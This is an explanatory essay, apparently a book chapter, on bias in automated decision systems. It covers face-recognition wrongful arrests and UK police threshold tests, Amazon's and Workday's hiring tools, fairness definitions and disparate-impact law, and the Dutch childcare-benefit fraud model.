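In October 2018, a man stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police used a poor-quality still from the shop's security video to search a database of photos, including driving licence photos. One of the candidates was an expired licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a nearby suburb and had not stolen the watches.

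Detroit detectives put the photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him on his front lawn in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The software made an error in the sense that it returned the wrong man, but this kind of search is designed to return a list of similar faces, and most or all of them will always be wrong. The detectives turned Williams from a candidate into a suspect without checking where he had been that day.

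The line-up added much less evidence than it seemed to, because the witness was repeating the software's comparison rather than checking it. A line-up normally helps because an innocent suspect is no more likely than the others to look like the culprit. But the software had selected Williams from a huge gallery because he looked like the man in the video, so a witness comparing six photos with her memory of that video was quite likely to choose him.

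Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules for its police. They may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed by a line-up. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to review the cases since 2017 in which its police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

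Other cases had similar failures. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking while she was eight months pregnant, although the video showed a suspect who wasn't pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes her case and counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States as of March 2026. The true number could be much higher, since defendants don't always learn that a face search led to their arrest. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes more recent cases in Florida, where officers treated search results as enough to justify an arrest.

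### The UK tests

British police have searched the Police National Database by face for over a decade. It holds about 19 million photos taken in custody, and police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software comes from Cognitec. Biometric Update noted that the police were using version 5.5 when the company already had version 5.9.

In December 2025, the government published an independent test of this software, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who weren't. The last five columns of the table show how often searches for people who weren't in the gallery returned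 at least one wrong candidate.

| Threshold | Found the right person | Wrong candidate: everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

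At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was 5.5% overall, but 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Newspapers reported that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women. That ratio is imprecise, because the test included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women was close to zero. The gap itself is not in doubt, since the 95% interval for Black women's rate runs from about 5% to 15%.

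The consequences also depend on how often the person police are searching for is in the gallery. Suppose that this is true in 300 of every 1,000 searches. At a threshold of 0.70, 1,000 searches for Black women would produce 299 lists that include the right person and 501 that contain only wrong ones. For white men, the figures would be 299 and 59. When a search produced a list, it would include the right person 84% of the time for white men, but only 37% of the time for Black women.

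The laboratory also estimated which groups would wrongly come top of the list if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women account for about 1% of arrests but would be 9% of the wrong top candidates at 0.70. White men account for 69% of arrests and would be 29% of the wrong top candidates. The laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. If police searched for all six groups equally often, Black women would be 37% of the wrong top candidates.

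The volunteers' photos in the test were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike stills from a security camera. The database in real use is also about 100 times larger, which gives far more opportunities for a false match. Both differences suggest that the system performs worse in real use at any given threshold, although nobody has published by how much.

### What the police did

Police chiefs knew about the problem more than a year before the public did. Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024. Their national council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

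Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard of it only about a week before publication. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The police and the Home Office refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use. The Home Office does state that, at the operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99% of searches. If this figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold was probably no higher than about 0.80, where the false positive rate for Black women is already 9.9%.

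The government's main defence was that people check every result. Its rules treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator must compare the faces, an investigating officer must review the result, and police must look for other evidence before acting.

In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know they needed more evidence before acting on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Others didn't make enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had searched with blurred photos or photos of several people. Forces had also kept custody photos they should have deleted, so people who shouldn't be in the gallery could be falsely matched.

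British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but this is weak evidence that there were none. CaraComp reports that the inspectors found police don't always record their use of face search, so someone could become a suspect with nothing in the file to explain why.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is up from 56% before the brief change of threshold, which suggests that police haven't gone back to the stricter setting. The Home Office had planned to try out a replacement algorithm, made by the French company Idemia, in early 2026. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), forces will be able to adopt a new algorithm from 2027.

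### Better data and higher thresholds

More balanced training data probably helps. The quick improvement after *Gender Shades* and the low false positive rates of Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces both suggest this. Neither is a controlled experiment, since the developers may have done other things differently too. Better training also can't supply detail missing from a dark or blurred picture, and the public doesn't benefit from an improved model until police install it. NIST lists the use of old algorithms as a risk for this reason.

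The Home Office describes the new algorithm as "without bias". Earlier it claimed, more carefully, that the algorithm can be used at settings with no significant variation between groups. The difference matters because the laboratory also found no statistically significant variation in the old algorithm's false positives at a threshold of 0.85. A test with 401 volunteers can easily miss a small difference, and the result applies only to the threshold tested.

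Raising the threshold is the quickest remedy. In the laboratory's test, an increase from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the share of people correctly found fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. ID Tech Wire reports that in an earlier test, NeoFace, the software that some British forces use with live cameras, gave no false positives at a threshold of 0.64 but showed a significant imbalance against Black people at 0.58 and below. The two products' scores are not comparable.

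The police had a reason to object, though, because their possible matches fell by three quarters, far more than the loss of correct matches in the laboratory. Most of the lost leads may have been wrong, or real security-camera pictures of the right person may often score below the stricter threshold. Police could find out by checking how many correct matches in a sample of solved cases would have met the stricter threshold, but they don't seem to have published any such analysis. Without it, the drop in leads isn't a good argument for the lower threshold, because the count of leads includes those to the wrong person.

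A strict threshold can also move the disparity from false positives to false negatives. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 99% of Asian men but only 83% of Black men. A miss in a criminal investigation mostly benefits the offender, but misses can also leave a victim's case unsolved or a missing person unidentified.

### Corroboration rules and bans

Corroboration rules address the step that went wrong in Detroit, and they protect people whatever the software's error rate. Their main weakness is that officers may not follow them. Britain had such a rule throughout, but its inspectors still found officers who didn't know about it. Having a second officer compare the same two faces adds little, for the same reason that the line-up added little. Detroit's version is better because it requires evidence from another source and rules out the line-up shortcut. Such a rule would be easier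 to enforce if police had to record every search and disclose it to the defence.

Rules about matches also don't cover whom police choose to scan. South Wales Police use a phone app to identify people whom officers stop. In 2025, 24% of the people they scanned came from ethnic minorities, compared with 7% of the local population and 11% of the people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). Software with no errors would not change this gap, because officers decide whom to scan. However, the force scanned only 271 people, and the figures don't show whether officers had good reason for each scan.

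Some campaigners want a ban for these reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers the technology too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). A flawless search could identify everyone in a photo of a protest, or everyone entering a clinic. Accuracy makes these uses more effective, and so more harmful if a government wants to intimidate people. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* warns that objections based on inaccuracy will become less convincing as the technology improves, while concerns about autonomy and democracy will remain.

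Face search does help police find dangerous people. The Home Office credits a pilot with fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months, including some of people wanted for rape or kidnap. The arrest count doesn't show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway. The Home Office also mentions a 10.5% fall in crime in the area, but this is much weaker evidence because it compares the area with the year before, not with similar areas that had no cameras.

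A ban would prevent both the wrongful arrests and the surveillance, but the police would solve fewer crimes. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends largely on how much one trusts the police and future governments, which accuracy tests cannot measure. A law could also restrict the technology without banning it, for example by allowing searches for suspects in serious crimes but forbidding searches at protests. The British government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for independent bias testing and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a police force from using the technology. It also promised to require police use to be proportionate, but how much that protects people will depend on who decides what is proportionate.

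## Screening job applicants

Hiring software is harder to test than face recognition because employers see how well applicants do a job only if they hire them. Developers have therefore often trained hiring software on employers' past choices, even though it is supposed to improve on those choices.

### Amazon's CV-scoring tool

In 2014, Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to build software to read CVs and rate applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people who knew about it. One of them said the company wanted to put in 100 CVs and hire the five highest-rated applicants. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs.

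The models learned from CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical staff were biased by sex. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges.

Amazon made the models neutral to these terms, but nobody could guarantee that they wouldn't sort men from women in other ways. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs, and gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants had. Neutralising thousands of ordinary words that men use slightly more often is much harder than neutralising one obvious word.

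The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had looked at the results. There is no evidence of how many women, if any, lost a job because of the tool.

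### Past decisions as labels

The usual explanation of Amazon's result is that the models copied past preferences. Suppose 800 men and 200 women who were equally good on average applied to a company, and its managers interviewed 20% of the men and 10% of the women. A model trained to predict who got an interview will learn that anything typical of women's CVs halves the chance of getting one. If nothing else in the CVs helps to predict interviews, every man scores 0.20 and every woman 0.10. If the company then interviews only the 180 highest scorers, it will interview no women, whereas its managers interviewed 160 men and 20 women.

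This is label bias, as in the example of the hospital that predicted cost. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman says that software that looks for CVs like those in its training data is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce.

Leaving out the applicant's gender does little to prevent this. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. The researchers converted the CVs, essays, transcripts and reference letters into lists of numbers, known as embeddings, and left out the field that recorded gender. A simple model could still tell men from women almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. Names and pronouns in the documents made this easy, but the researchers warn that traces of gender often remain even after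 someone removes such obvious clues.

They also question the usual explanation of Amazon's result. A model can penalise the word "women's" even when the past decisions were fair, if its data omit something relevant to the job that differs between men and women. Suppose the best predictor of success in a job is experience with a particular kind of hardware, male applicants are more likely to have it, and the software doesn't extract it from CVs. The word "women's" will then help to predict who lacks the experience, and the model will mark down women whose CVs contain the word, including those who have the experience.

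Something similar happened with the master's applications, but in the other direction. A model trained on the admissions officers' actual scores, which ran from 4 to 20, rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version, give or take 0.56. When the researchers used more information, including past student performance, the difference almost disappeared. This suggests that the officers hadn't been biased and that the first model was using gender as a substitute for missing facts.

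Dastin's report doesn't show exactly what outcome Amazon's models were trained to predict, so either or both explanations could be right. The distinction matters because biased decisions require a different label, while the remedy for missing facts is better inputs.

The researchers propose having a language model mark each application against hundreds of criteria written by experts, such as grades and work experience, and basing the prediction on those marks alone. They tested this by adding an artificial advantage for men to the officers' scores and training models on the altered scores. Using the criteria reduced the gap between the sexes and improved the quality of the students selected, as measured by the original scores. An employer would first have to agree on the criteria, which is much of the work of defining a good employee.

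### Swapping the name on a CV

Economists have a simple way to test for discrimination in hiring. They send employers CVs that are identical except for the name. In a well-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applicants called Emily or Greg got significantly more callbacks than applicants called Lakisha or Jamal. The same test works on software, and *Mitigating Label Bias* defines the result as

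bias = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))]

Here X is an application, h is the model's score, and T(X, m) and T(X, f) are versions of the application edited to look male and female. If the male version of a CV scores 72 and the female version 69, the difference is 3. The bias is the average of these differences over all applications.

Two formal definitions of fairness are close to this test. Dwork and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar results. For scores, it can be written as

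|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where d(x, y) measures how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the job. Two CVs that differ only in the name have a distance of zero, so they must get the same score. For most pairs of applicants, however, somebody has to decide what the distance is. People who disagree about whether a career break matters will disagree about d, and the definition can't settle it for them.

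Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed counterfactual fairness in a paper of that name. It requires that for a person in group a with characteristics x,

P(result if in group a | x, a) = P(result if in group b | x, a)

Counterfactual fairness is more demanding than a name swap, which leaves the rest of the applicant's history unchanged. It requires a theory of what else in that history would have been different. For example, if the captain of the women's chess club had been born a boy, he couldn't have captained that club, and might have gone to a different college and chosen a different subject.

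Some philosophers and lawyers object that neither version makes sense. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex cannot be changed while everything else stays fixed, because being a woman in a given society partly consists of the roles and expectations that go with it. Race raises the same problem. Derek Mobley, whose lawsuit against the software company Workday is the main legal test of hiring software, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, on his CV. If a tester changes only his name, the CV still suggests he is Black. If the tester changes the college too, the altered CV no longer shows the same education, and there is no fact about where a white Derek Mobley would have studied.

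The objection is a good reason not to treat the test as a complete measure of discrimination, but the test is still useful. If a score falls when only the name changes, the employer has no obvious defence, whichever account of race and sex is correct. However, passing the test is much weaker evidence of fairness than failing it is of discrimination, since a model could mark down every Morehouse graduate and still pass.

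### Audits of language models

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to rate CVs without training a model of their own. Swapping the names on CVs is a good way to test these systems, because a researcher can run thousands of swaps in a day.

Studies have found different racial and gender biases in language models used to screen job applicants. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested how closely models matched CVs to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in 11%. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five chat models score about 361,000 CVs. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men got lower ones, and the paper estimated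 that this could change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the method. Wilson and Caliskan measured the similarity between two documents, while the other teams asked the models for a judgement. Karvonen and Marks found that the models looked fair with simple prompts, but that gaps appeared when they added realistic details such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A vendor that tests its product with a simple prompt could therefore miss a bias that appears when customers use it. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies,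 so an employer can't assume that the bias still has the same size or direction, and needs to test the model and prompt it uses.

A gap of 1 to 3 points is small for one application, but the same model can mark down the same person at hundreds of firms, whereas a biased manager affects only the applicants to one firm.

### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, include a rule of thumb for comparing groups' selection rates. If one group's rate is less than four fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer interviews 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 female applicants. The rates are 30% and 20%, and their ratio is 20/30 = 0.67, which is below the 80% threshold.

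The rule is a loose version of demographic parity, and it is crude because the ratio doesn't reflect the number of applicants. If the employer had interviewed 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the difference would be one person. An employer that takes 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.84, although a gap of 800 people is very unlikely to be due to chance. Disparities can also build up over several stages. If a CV screen, an online test and an interview each have a ratio of 0.85, each stage passes, but women get through all three at only 61% of the rate for men.

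Human employers can fail the test too. Researchers studying age discrimination sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 18.7% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14.0% of those aged about 50 or 65, a ratio of 0.75. The test covers race, sex and ethnic group, not age, and applies to one employer at a time, but the ratio suggests what software may learn if it copies employers' decisions.

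### Equal callback rates and hidden bias

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used the same experiment to test a common fix called resampling. They trained classifiers to predict callbacks, then retrained them after randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate.

Real applicants differ in many ways, so a difference in callback rates doesn't prove discrimination. But the experiment's designers had made the CVs comparable across ages, so without discrimination the rates should have been about equal. Sariola and colleagues used this to correct the labels. They estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback. They then changed the most suspicious decisions in pairs, taking a callback from a younger applicant and giving one to an older applicant, until the rates matched.

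The table shows the results for one type of model, a random forest. Each classifier picked the top 16% of applicants. A false positive here is an applicant the classifier picked whose label is "no callback", so a positive gap favours younger applicants.

| Training data | Labels used for the test | False positive rate, younger minus older |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Resampled | Original | −3.1 points |
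| Resampled | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 points |

A classifier trained on resampled data still favoured younger applicants when it was tested on the repaired labels, and for a neural network the gap was 9.5 points. When the same classifier was tested on the original decisions, resampling seemed to have overcorrected and given older applicants a slight advantage. Resampling failed because it balanced the totals without correcting any decision. If an employer had rejected an applicant for being 65, that applicant was either removed from the data or kept as an example of a bad candidate.

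The problem grew when the researchers made older applicants less likely than younger ones to speak Spanish, a skill employers liked. In the most extreme version, where 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke it, the neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels and younger applicants by 27 points on the repaired ones.

These results, like the experiments with student records, show that biased labels can mislead a fairness test. They are weaker evidence that the proposed repair works. Nobody can check whether the researchers changed the right people's labels, and the classifier that did best was tested on labels repaired by the same method as its training data. The study also covers only age and two fairly simple types of model.

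### Do screening tools predict job performance?

Sariola's classifiers were not much better than guessing at predicting callbacks, with AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.59. The applicants were invented, so the data can't show whether those who got callbacks would have been good employees.

Psychologists who study conventional selection methods usually report the correlation between test results and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) estimates this correlation at 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, and 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in performance. A test like that can still be useful to an employer with hundreds of applicants, but its predictions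 about any one of them can be far off.

Even these figures are disputed, because of selective labels. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the test will seem less useful among them than it is among all applicants. Researchers have to correct for this, and earlier estimates for cognitive tests were about 0.5 partly because the corrections were larger.

Software vendors publish much less evidence. A tool that compares the skills on a CV with those in an advertisement may save recruiters time, but a close match in wording doesn't show that someone can do the job, and applicants can copy the wording. An employer could test the tool by having it score every applicant for a year, hiding the scores from recruiters, and later comparing them with how well the people it hired performed. Sales figures or error counts, where the job produces them, would be a safer measure of performance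 than managers' ratings.

A disparity is also harder to justify when a test predicts poorly. An employer might reasonably defend a test that excludes more women than men if it identifies people who can do dangerous work safely. If the test doesn't predict anything, it excludes those women with no benefit to the employer.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use software to replace or substantially assist their hiring decisions to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

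The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule, by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the employer doesn't have to reach 0.8 or any other figure. A tool could have a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit law, although publishing that figure might lead to a lawsuit under another law. The audit needn't cover age or disability, or check whether the tool predicts job performance. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison is of little use for judging an employer who interviews only the top 5% of applicants, because two groups can have similar shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

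Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

The city has not checked compliance very closely either. The responsible department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The law has made some figures public, but there is no good evidence that it has reduced discrimination.

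### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use the software (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with Workday's customers and was rejected every time.

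Some of the rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs say this suggests that no person had read the applications. They also allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing staff, so that it favors applicants like them. Workday denies this.

Mobley's experience doesn't prove much by itself. Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of his applications had the same chance, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 3,000. But someone who applies for competitive jobs might have a 1% chance each time, and more than a third of such applicants would get 100 straight rejections. Only a comparison of large groups could show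 whether the software made a difference.

Workday's defence is that it doesn't make the decisions. It told Fortune (2025) that its customers keep "full control and human oversight", and that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements and are not trained to identify race, age or disability. The lack of such training doesn't answer the main accusation. Amazon's models weren't trained to identify women either, and a claim of disparate impact doesn't require the software to identify anyone's group.

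Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead in 2024 on the theory of disparate impact but rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment laws, supported him at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The agency cited its own guidance on hiring software, which it later deleted.

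In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a collective, or group. Workday argued that it made no recommendations and that the group therefore had no members. The court pointed out that one of Workday's tools rates an applicant's match to a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and that a "low" rating could count as denying a recommendation. The approval required only plausible allegations, not proof, and it only let the plaintiffs notify others who might want to join.

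Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law protects employees but not applicants. Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let the company appeal before the case ended.

Workday says it rigorously tests its products for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request to see the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants, because Workday didn't control them. These rulings may be legally correct, but they allow the company to tell the public that it tests for bias without showing what it found.

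In June 2026, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the software from its Californian headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that she also kept a claim under federal disability law alleging that the software uses "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the correct procedure to add it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that, under the ruling, Workday as a vendor can be directly liable under Californian law for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable.

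In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, Workday argues that there is no evidence its software scored most of these people, since each customer chooses whether to switch the features on. It also says that the plaintiffs' own expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that the people who joined described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

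The last argument is weak because it doesn't compare rates. Almost everyone who applies for many jobs is rejected by some employers and hears nothing from others, so it is little evidence that both happened at employers with and without the features. If older applicants did just as badly relative to younger ones at employers without the features, the features would be unlikely to be the cause. The missing ages are a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, who have to show a difference between age groups.

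Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### How US disparate-impact law works

Disparate impact entered US employment law in 1971 with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black people, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

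Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

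The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which would exclude more women than men. The requirement would be lawful for a job that involves lifting such weights and unlawful for a desk job. For a warehouse where the heaviest box weighs 60 pounds, a 60-pound test would be an obvious alternative.

### The federal retreat

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact claims a low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion at the request of the EEOC's chair. The opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal results whether or not the employer probably intended to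 discriminate.

The opinion would change each of the three steps. Applicants would need stronger proof that the practice itself caused the disparity. Employers would only have to show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and common methods such as aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. Applicants would also need specific evidence of an alternative that works equally well.

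The government plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulations under the federal law on credit discrimination. The imaginary lender that refuses anyone with less than five years of credit history would then not have to justify under that law the effect on young people and immigrants.

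The change has limited reach. The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts don't have to follow it, and private lawsuits and state laws remain. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion "does not amend Title VII". Mobley's age claim also rests on a separate statute. Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

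Supporters of the change argue that the old rules pushed employers into discriminating. Their main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and so denied promotions to people who had earned them. Almost every requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who want to avoid lawsuits may quietly aim to hire certain proportions of each group. The worry is more serious for software, because a vendor can keep removing inputs until the ratio of selection rates reaches 0.8, even if the predictions get worse.

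But the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven in 2009, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. So employers who overreact in this way were already breaking the law. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the statute on the second step. In 1989 the Supreme Court put the burden on applicants to prove that a practice was unjustified, and Congress reversed this two years later. Presuming that common practices are job-related returns much of that burden to applicants. The Black workers in *Griggs* might not win under the new reading, since a power company could plausibly say that an intelligence test served a valid purpose.

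A test centred on intent also works poorly for software. Amazon's engineers don't seem to have wanted to exclude women, and tried to stop their models from doing so. If a company had used those models to hire people, the women it rejected would have had little evidence of intent to show a judge.

The third step could work better for software than for older methods. A fire department can't easily find out how a different exam would have turned out, but a developer can train several models on the same data in an afternoon and compare their accuracy and their effect on each group. Applicants can't do this without the model and the data. If the courts adopt the Justice Department's reading, applicants will have to produce specific evidence of a better alternative, and under rulings like the one on Workday's bias tests, a company may be able to withhold the best evidence.

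## Welfare-fraud models at the Dutch tax authority and in Rotterdam

Welfare offices, much like employers, have incomplete records, because they learn who has broken the rules only among the people they investigate. Two Dutch public bodies trained fraud models on such records. The tax authority scored claims for childcare benefit, and its model became part of a scandal that led the government to resign in 2021. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients, and later gave journalists enough of its model to run it themselves.

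### The childcare-benefit model

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It pays in advance and calculates the entitlement afterwards, so it often has to reclaim money, and a fraudster can disappear before anyone checks. From 2011, politicians pushed for tougher enforcement. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

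Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the tax authority adopted in 2013. The model learned from earlier applications which characteristics were associated with inaccurate claims, and used them to score new applications and renewals. Inaccuracy is a poor proxy for fraud, because it covers both a parent who forgets a signature and a gang that claims for children who don't exist.

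One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it got higher scores. Nationality had some relevance, since foreign nationals qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country legally, but the tax authority could have used less intrusive information.

When a claim received a high score, the tax authority immediately suspended the payments, and a civil servant reviewed the claim and asked the parent for more evidence. The civil servant couldn't see which information had produced the score. Even a parent whose claim was correct could lose the money for childcare while trying to prove it.

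In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published the findings of its investigation in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It found that the tax authority had broken the law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, by using nationality in the model, and by using nationality to look for organised fraud. It judged the last two practices to be discriminatory as well.

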